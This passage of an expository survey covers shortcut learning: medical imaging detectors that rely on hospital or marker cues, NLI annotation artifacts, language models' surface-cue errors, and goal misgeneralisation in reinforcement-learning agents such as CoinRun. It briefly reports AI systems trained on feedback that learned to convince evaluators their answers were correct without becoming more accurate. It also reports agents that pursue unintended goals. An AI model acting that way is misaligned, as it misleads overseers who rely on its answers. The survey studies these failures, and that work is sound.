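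The researchers built their first dataset in the common way, by combining 408 radiographs from a public COVID-19 collection, largely copied from the figures of scientific articles, with the 112,120 NIH radiographs, all of which predated the disease. The second dataset came from the Valencia region of Spain, where the same research team had published both the 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients and the 96,270 of other patients. The researchers expected it to contain fewer spurious cues.

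DeGrave and colleagues trained detectors on each dataset and tested them on both. Detectors trained on the first dataset averaged an AUC of 0.995 on new images from the same sources and 0.70 on the Spanish images. Those trained on the Spanish data scored 0.992 on new Spanish images and 0.76 on the first dataset. Using data from a single region barely reduced the gap.

The reason is probably that the Spanish data had the same basic flaw. One collection held all the COVID-19 cases and came from many hospitals, while the other held all the remaining patients and came from a single hospital in earlier years. The source still predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. Such data are all the more important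 because, as Janizek explained to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), techniques that reduce milder associations fail when the link between disease and data source is perfect.

The team also tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better on outside data. Images from scientific articles might show more obvious disease than ordinary hospital images, but the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

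### The cues behind the COVID-19 scores

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues the detectors were using. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these other features to assess COVID-19. Some probably reflected how the patient had stood or lain in front of the scanner.

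The researchers added a second method, based on generated images, to capture a wider range of cues. They trained one network to turn radiographs without COVID-19 into convincing imitations of COVID-19 radiographs, and another to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish the imitations from real images, which pushed the first two to change whatever distinguished the groups. Training also required that an image converted and then converted back match the original, which discouraged needless changes.

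To convert the images, the networks added or removed clouding in the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. But they also frequently added or removed markers and altered the borders of the images. The detectors usually assigned a converted image to its new class, so the changes included most of what the detectors relied on.

Finally, the researchers edited individual images by hand. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive radiograph and a negative one. The detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even odds for the negative image, and fell only from over 99.9% to about 99% for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the estimates far less. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the estimate from about 1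 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. These edits show that the cues affected the detector, but two examples are too few to establish how much of its overall score came from them.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found an even larger gap in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, using COVID-19 images from Germany and images of other pneumonia from the NIH. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUC below 0.5 means that the network ranked patients worse than chance, which strongly suggests that it relied on a cue associated with the opposite diagnosis there. When both classes of training images came from the Valencia region, the AUC was 0.96 on new images from the same source and 0.63 on images from elsewhere.

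This group had cropped the images to the area around the lungs to remove letters, dates and arrows, but the gap still appeared. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) identifies contrast and sharpness as two cues that cropping does not remove. Both depend on the scanner and its settings, and they affect the whole image, including the lungs.

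### Where external validation falls short

External validation exposed shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors, but it catches only cues that change between hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If men made up a larger share of COVID-19 patients everywhere, a detector could score better by recognising men, even in an external test. The researchers therefore suspected that shortcuts contributed even to the external score of 0.70, and concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance reflected signs of the disease.

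Medical treatment can create cues of this kind too. As Zech and colleagues noted, many radiographs of patients with a collapsed lung show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network may learn to find the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. It could do well at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but miss emergency patients who have not yet received a tube. Testers need images that show the disease without the treatment, or the treatment without the disease, and hospitals may have few of these.

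### Adding one disease to a real radiograph

Image generators can now make such images. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, March 2026) presents a tool that takes a real radiograph and a short text request, such as "right upper lobe mass", and returns an edited version with that finding. This is a counterfactual edit, like pasting a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, except that it adds a disease.

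RoentMod combines RoentGen, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted to produce chest radiographs from text, with Stable Diffusion's method for editing an existing picture. It requires no further training. The tool compresses the radiograph into a list of numbers, adds a limited amount of random noise, and then removes the noise in steps, guided by the text request. A small amount of noise preserves most of the patient's anatomy, while a larger amount leaves more room for the new disease but also for unwanted changes.

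A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited images. They judged 93% realistic and found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases for six conditions, including pneumonia. The rates were lower for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), and the researchers dropped both from the later experiments.

They then added one disease at a time to radiographs with no recorded findings and ran the original and edited images through four existing models that each score several diseases at once. In every model, adding one disease changed the scores for all the others tested. A model that judged each disease on its own signs should have raised its score for the added disease and left the scores for unrelated diseases alone.

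Cooke and colleagues measured these changes by how many percentiles an image moved up the model's ranking. In Ark+, the model that relied least on such shortcuts of the four, adding a lung mass raised the typical image by 20 to 58 percentile points for the other diseases. In ElixrB, scores for pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 points. The researchers suggest that the models had partly learned to recognise patients who were generally ill. Diseases often occur together in hospital records, so general signs of illness help to predict each of them.

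### What retraining repaired

The same edits can serve as training data. Cooke and colleagues trained a new network on NIH radiographs and edited versions of them. Each image and its edit had the same patient, scanner and hospital, so the network had to use the disease itself to tell them apart. The table compares its AUCs with those of an existing network trained only on real NIH images. Both were tested on NIH test images and on PadChest, a Spanish collection that neither network had trained on.

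| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edits | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

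Most of the gains shrank at the outside hospital, and the gain for pneumonia almost disappeared. Ark+, which had trained on much larger collections, scored 0.877 for pneumonia on PadChest even though it used shortcuts. Removing one kind of shortcut does not give a model the variety of patients and scanners found in a larger collection.

On edited images, the new network's scores for unrelated diseases mostly stopped rising. But because each edited image had received exactly one disease, the edits introduced a new spurious correlation. The network learned to treat one disease as evidence against the others, and it underestimated diseases that occurred together. The researchers suggest adding several diseases to the same image, which they had not yet tried.

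The edits also added findings that the researchers had not requested. When they asked for oedema, the readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images. That is medically plausible, since heart trouble often causes oedema, but an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for every other disease. Oedema appeared in 46% of the images edited to show an enlarged heart. If a model's score for an enlarged heart rises after someone adds pneumonia, the model may be detecting an enlarged heart that the edit also introduced.

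This weakens some of the evidence for shortcuts more than the rest. Ark+ and ElixrB tended to report oedema whatever the researchers had added, and some of those reports may have been correct. Unrequested findings explain less of the change in hernia scores, because the readers rarely saw medically unrelated conditions. Heat maps of one model also highlighted the added disease when the model was scoring a different one. The generator may still leave traces that people can't see but that a model could respond to.

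### Auditing the data before training

RoentMod tests a finished model, after the developers have collected the data and paid for the training. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for likely shortcuts in the data before training. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed it, and the wider press covered it in the summer of 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example of a shortcut in skin images from two clinics. A cancer clinic often photographs growths beside a ruler and a general clinic does not, so a model can learn that rulers indicate cancer.

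G-AUDIT measures the utility and detectability of every recorded attribute in a dataset, such as the patient's age or the type of scanner. Utility is how much knowing the attribute helps predict the label. Detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or text itself. An attribute needs both to become a shortcut. In the data of Zech and colleagues, the hospital had both, since it predicted pneumonia and a network could recognise it almost perfectly. If pneumonia had been equally common at the two hospitals, the hospital would have been just as detectable but would have had no utility.

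Drenkow and colleagues tried the tool on a public collection of 25,331 images of skin growths, where the task was to separate malignant from benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

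The three attributes with the highest risk describe the image files, not the patients. They probably reflect the clinic or the camera, and an audit restricted to age, sex and skin colour would have missed them. The researchers had resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, but a network could still infer the original height.

To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial cue whose usefulness they knew to the data, trained models on it, and measured how much the models' AUC fell when the cue stopped working. For a cue as useful as image height, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case because it assumes that a model detects the cue perfectly and uses it fully.

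The tool also worked on other kinds of data. In medical notes that the researchers checked for stigmatising language, clinical specialty was a more likely shortcut than race or sex in two of three tasks. In intensive care records, the most detectable attributes included missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature. *Data AUDIT* (2023) describes an earlier version that reliably found nearly invisible marks its developers had planted in medical images.

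G-AUDIT can assess only attributes that somebody has recorded. In the pneumonia data, it could have flagged the hospital or the department, but not the reversed black and white unless somebody had recorded that too. Even if G-AUDIT rates an attribute as high-risk, a model trained on the data may not use it.

Other tools look for shortcuts in a trained model's activations, but false alarms are a serious problem. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detection methods on artificial activations, some with a planted shortcut and some without. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms but missed the weakest planted shortcuts, which only five methods detected.

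## Language models that answer from surface cues

People who write the examples in a text dataset leave traces that can give away the answer. Researchers studied these traces most closely in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must say whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). In the late 2010s, many researchers treated success at this task as a sign that a model understood language.

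### Answering without the first sentence

Two large collections dominated this work. SNLI has about 550,000 sentence pairs based on photo captions, and MultiNLI has about 425,000 from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The SNLI instructions included the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with the hypotheses "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

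Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. A partial-input test checks this by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues used a neural network (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018).

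| Test data | Most common label | Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues tested their classifier, which read only one sentence of each pair, on ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that read both sentences (80.6%).

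The cues came from shortcuts workers used to write quickly. To contradict a caption, they added "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For a statement that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses often added a reason or purpose, so they tended to be longer. The sample hypotheses in the instructions use several of these tricks, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers followed those examples.

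No single word accounts for much of the score, and deleting the examples in which a word gives away the label can create new cues. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word would all be entailments or neutral, so "no" would predict those labels instead.

The partial-input test shows that a dataset contains cues, but not that a model given both sentences uses them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that this model used the cues, though the second group may also be harder for other reasons. The model must also have used other information, or it would have failed most of the second group.

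Language models also leave cues when they write such sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only the hypothesis score well on pairs written by language models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences worked better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that different models leave similar cues.

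### Three rules that usually work

A model that uses both sentences can also rely on a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models compared the words of the two sentences without working out who did what to whom. The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". The two premises form a minimal pair, meaning they differ in one small way that changes the right answer. A model that checks only whether the premise contains all the hypothesis's words will answer "entailment" both times.

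The researchers described three such rules and built a test, HANS, from sentences on which the rules succeed or fail. HANS has 30 sentence patterns with 1,000 examples each, and the right answer is "entailment" for half of the examples. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, on MultiNLI and then tested it. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. The table gives its scores on HANS and, for each rule, a sentence pair on which the rule fails.

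| Rule: accept the hypothesis if it is... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise (word overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
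| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50%, because HANS counts "neutral" and "contradiction" as one answer. Crowd workers scored 75% where the answer was "entailment" and 77% where it was not, so the sentences were fairly difficult, but their mistakes did not follow the three rules. Linguists scored 97%. Three older kinds of model scored 11% or less wherever a rule gave the wrong answer.

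The training data show why the ordinary test missed this. The word-overlap rule gives the right answer in 2,158 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples and the wrong one in 261, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. On a test set with the same mix, a model that always followed the rule would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. About half of the 261 exceptions also have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care", so a model can handle those with a second shortcut.

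McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples built on the HANS patterns to the training data. BERT scored 100% on HANS, and its MultiNLI score barely changed. But when they left some patterns out of the added examples, BERT did not always generalise to the missing ones. In one run, the added examples included passive premises with hypotheses that did not follow from them, but none with hypotheses that did. BERT then got every example of the missing kind wrong, probably because it had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of "not entailment".

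### A hundred copies of one model

The HANS scores came from a single training run of each model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top, both of which depend on the random seed.

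On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer, the scores ranged from 5% to 55%. On sentence pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", they ranged from 0% to 66%. This is underspecification in a language task, since nobody could tell from the ordinary test scores which copies used word order.

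The copies behaved much more alike on the other two rules. On examples where the rule gives the wrong answer, even the best copy scored only 14% for the subsequence rule and 24% for the constituent rule. The training data seem to have led all the copies to the same mistake.

Later researchers found a matching difference in the weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that handled word order and those that relied on overlap lie in separate regions of low loss. Gradually changing one copy's weights into another's makes performance collapse along the way if the two copies are in different regions, but not if they are in the same one.

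### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

The models in these experiments date from 2018 and 2019, and each learned one narrow task from one dataset. Chat models learn from far more varied text, but that text has regularities too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models link a sentence's grammatical pattern to its subject matter. If geography questions often have the form "Where is Paris located?", a model could use that form as a cue to the kind of answer wanted.

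The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as Paris and France. The statements for each type of fact had their own sequence of parts of speech. The researchers then asked the models to complete the pairs in new wordings. Some wordings kept the sentence pattern but replaced key words with opposites or random words, some rephrased the sentence, and some put a pair into the pattern used for another type of fact. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned models gave the expected completion.

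| OLMo 2 size (parameters) | Trained wording | Opposite words, same pattern | Random words, same pattern | Rephrased | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 24% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 22% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 13% | 84% | 40% |

Memorised pairs would explain why opposite words made so little difference, but accuracy should then have held up when the pattern changed, and it fell by 41 to 54 points. The larger models did better with rephrasing but no better with another subject's pattern. In the paper's most striking example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the low scores for random words suggest that such cases are uncommon.

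The researchers built the link between pattern and subject into the training data, so this experiment shows that models can learn it but not how often they do. Shaib and colleagues tested three existing models, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o, on tasks from a public instruction-tuning collection. When they rewrote sentences about the sentiment of tweets in another subject's pattern, using synonyms for the original words, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85% to 48%, while Maverick's stayed at 33%. On an inference task, Maverick's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%. GPT-4o's results on the tweets suggested that it also relied on the pattern. The evidence for the larger models is mixed, and it predates the models of 2026.

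### The car wash question

In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of failure, in which an obvious cue (the short distance) conflicts with an unstated constraint.

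They first tested 14 models on 142 such questions, and the models answered 84.2% correctly on average. The models did worst, averaging 61.5%, when an object had to be present at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. On other kinds of constraint, such as a shop that does not offer the service, the models averaged between 82% and 93%.

But a model that always recommends driving would get the car wash question right without considering the car. The researchers therefore wrote 100 minimal pairs, in which a small edit removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. For example, a couch is too heavy to carry, but replacing it with a lamp makes walking the right answer. A pair went into the test only if human raters agreed on the answers. Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026.

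The main score is how often a model chose the option the constraint required when the constraint applied, minus how often it chose that option after the edit. A model that ignores the constraint scores 0, even if it always picks the cautious option, and a perfect model scores 1. The last column covers only questions in which an object has to be present.

| Model | Chose the required option | Still chose it after the edit | Difference | Required option, presence questions |
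|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
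| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | not reported |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on the original questions, but it chose the cautious option in 18% of answers when the constraint was removed. Every model made this error more often than it missed a real constraint. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep.

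Automatic grading can go wrong here too. When Li and colleagues gave an AI grader the constraint from the original question, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions as wrong. When they gave it only the question and its correct answer, its grades matched the true result every time.

To see how the cue and the constraint combine, the researchers also tested seven open models, whose output probabilities they could read directly, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The score was log p(walk) − log p(drive), which is positive when the model gives walking the higher probability. The score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for fetching coffee, but started lower, whereas a model that treated the car as indispensable would have had a negative score for the car wash at every distance.

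At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's preference for walking was +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. The constraint weakened this preference but did not overcome it until the distance reached 2 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that consistently recommended driving to a car wash 100 metres away. But it had little preference for walking even for coffee (+0.9 at 10 metres), so a similar reduction was enough to make its answer correct.

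### Reading the cue's influence from hidden states

Testing a model on several versions of every question is slow, and a user normally asks only one. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tried to predict from a model's activations, before it answers, whether irrelevant details would affect its answer. They wrote four versions of each of 155 physics problems. For most problems, the versions differ only in an irrelevant detail, and for a few, they state the same quantity in different units. A computer algebra program checked that the right answer is the same across versions.

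One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5-7B answered 36 joules, correctly, whatever the area. Yet as the area grew from 10 to 80 square metres, the probability it assigned to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8. For each group, the researchers measured the largest fall from the first version to any of the others:

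S = max over j of [log p(correct answer | version 1) − log p(correct answer | version j)]

A group counted as sensitive if S was at least 0.5, meaning the probability had fallen by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on 50% of 140 groups and Llama-3.1-8B on 23%. The effect was largest in some problems where the irrelevant number nearly matched the answer, such as a torque of 6.9 beside a correct answer of 6.928. Sensitivity is a change in confidence, so a model may still answer all four versions in a sensitive group correctly.

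The researchers trained a probe on Qwen's activations at the last word of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. It predicted sensitivity with an AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.747 for a probe that read only one version. A classifier using only the words of the problem reached 0.651, so the activations held additional information. But a predictor based on how uncertain the model was about its next word required less computation and reached 0.727, and the difference from the main probe was well within the margin of error. Another probe, trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, scored 0.766. Much of what the main probe detected may therefore have been general difficulty or uncertainty.

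Mishra and colleagues got stronger evidence by switching off four attention heads, which pass information between words, in one layer of Qwen. This removed the fall in confidence on 20 strongly sensitive groups and usually reversed it, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Accuracy on other problems stayed about the same. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or a DeepSeek model.

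In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) set out to distinguish cues that a model relies on from those it merely records. Singh trained one probe for the task and another for the cue, then measured how closely their directions aligned in small versions of Llama and Gemma, with about a billion parameters each. When nearly all the negative film reviews in training were in capitals, the directions aligned and Llama's accuracy on normal text fell from 93% to 49%.

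Low alignment is not good evidence that a model ignores a cue. When the cue was a speaker label before each review, alignment stayed low, which Singh interprets as a sign that the cue did little harm. But Llama scored 30 points lower on reviews without the label than on reviews with it, twice its gap for word overlap in MultiNLI, where alignment did indicate a problem.

### Scale and explicit reasoning

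The best results on the car wash questions partly support the common view that such errors will disappear as models grow and learn to reason step by step. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed a presence constraint in the paired test, and DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly exceeded the human reference overall. But even these three models applied absent constraints in 12% to 18% of their answers, which a test without the edited questions would not have revealed. Models released since July 2026 may do better.

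Size alone was a poor predictor of performance. All four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, recommended walking to the car wash. On the broader set of questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 71%, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 75%. The strongest models differ from the weaker ones in both size and training, so it is unclear from their results which of these helped.

Asking models to reason explicitly helped little. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, telling them to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model reliably improved the paired score, by 0.04. Listing the conditions raised GPT-5.4's score on the broader test by nine points but slightly lowered its score on the minimal pairs. The study did not vary how long models reason before answering, so it does not show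 whether more reasoning would help.

Training a model to reason may make it less sensitive to irrelevant details, but does not necessarily remove the problem. In the physics experiment, a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning was sensitive on 27% of the groups, compared with 50% for Qwen2.5-7B. But the DeepSeek model was also more than four times as large, and the researchers did not confirm how their measurement related to its written reasoning.

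The form of a model's reasoning may also affect whether it relies on surface cues. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied COCONUT, a method in which a model carries out intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead of words. When the training data favoured certain answer options, or came with passages full of material related to the answer, COCONUT models consistently relied on those cues. A person could not look for the shortcut by reading the intermediate steps.

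## Agents that keep their skills but not the intended behaviour in a new setting

An agent takes a series of actions, such as the moves in a video game, whereas a classifier gives one answer to each input. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making the actions that lead to a reward more likely. An agent trained this way may act skilfully in a new setting but work towards something its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, the best known of which uses a game called CoinRun.

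### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents avoided the enemies and obstacles as well as before, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

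The reward could not prevent this, even though it was correct and given only for coins. In every training level, "move right" and "go to the coin" lead to the same place, so an agent that follows either rule collects the same 10 points. An in-distribution test would also have given both kinds of agent the same score. This is another case of underspecification, with a reward in place of labels, and the agents learned the rule that was apparently easier to learn.

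Even an agent that cannot see coins will run into some of them by accident. The researchers estimated how often this would happen and found that their agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so the coin still had some influence on them.

Adding a little variety to the training levels largely fixed the problem. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, but varied the coin's position instead of the share of unusual levels. Placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect it wherever it appeared in the test.

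### Goal misgeneralisation and loss of competence

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent keeps its capabilities outside the training distribution but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. If the agent instead stops doing anything sensible, as when a CoinRun agent gets stuck or runs into an enemy, they call it a capability generalisation failure. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, while a capable one can bring about very bad outcomes.

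Goal misgeneralisation also differs from goal misspecification, in which developers set a goal that imperfectly captures what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of feedback that made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Such a system scores well on its training reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on its training reward once the coin has moved.

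The word "goal" needs some justification, since an agent that always moves right may have nothing more than a habit. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path, written τ. One explanation treats it as an agent with some goal R, and the other as a device, a fixed rule that turns each observation into a move. The probability of the path under the first explanation is an average over all the goals the agent might have, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

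p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

The probability under the second explanation, p_device(τ), is a similar average over all possible devices. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device on average. The researchers tried this on paths through a 20 × 20 grid. They generated the paths with simple rules instead of a trained network. In the table, a smaller number means a more probable path.

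| Type of path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test distinguishes the misdirected path from the incompetent one, but it requires a list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, and the computation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. For CoinRun, the researchers inferred the goal from the agents' behaviour.

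An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the intended goal. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest they opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents put off opening the last chests and went out of their way to collect keys they could not use.

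### How much variety training needs

The share of unusual levels needed to teach agents the intended behaviour differs between games, and the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied this share in three similar games. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze, and the agents learned to follow the cheese only when it lay elsewhere in about 10% of levels. Agents in the keys and chests game also needed about 10%. In the third, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough.

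Rare exceptions may have little effect on training. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point in any level, and the cheese lies away from the corner in a share α of the levels. An agent that always runs to the corner gets full marks in the other levels, so it loses at most α points on average. If α is 0.01, its average is within 0.01 points of the best possible. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and a method that stops within 0.01 points of it may produce this agent. The calculation shows only that this is possible, and whether it happens also depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

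Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested training methods that choose levels by regret, the best achievable score in a level minus the agent's score. For an agent that always runs to the corner, regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and close to 1 when it is elsewhere, so these methods train the agent on more of the unusual levels. Choosing levels by low score alone would also pick mazes where the cheese can't be reached, which teach the agent nothing.

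All the regret-based methods trained agents to follow the cheese even when it lay away from the corner in only 1% of the original levels. Ordinary training failed at that share. The strongest version worked in all three games with as few as one unusual level in 100,000, but it used a program that calculated the best achievable score exactly. A version that estimated the best score from the agent's past attempts did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game. These methods also need a way to create or find unusual levels and a reward that is correct in them. Both are easier to provide in a simulated maze than in most real tasks.

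### The actor and the critic

The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall that always stood beside the coin, rather than just moving right. Langosco and colleagues could examine this because their agents had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value the wall. Neither had learned the intended goal,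 and knowing the critic's mistake would not have been enough to predict the actor's behaviour.

### The cheese channels of a maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained maze-solving networks with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network had 3.5 million parameters and was trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares.

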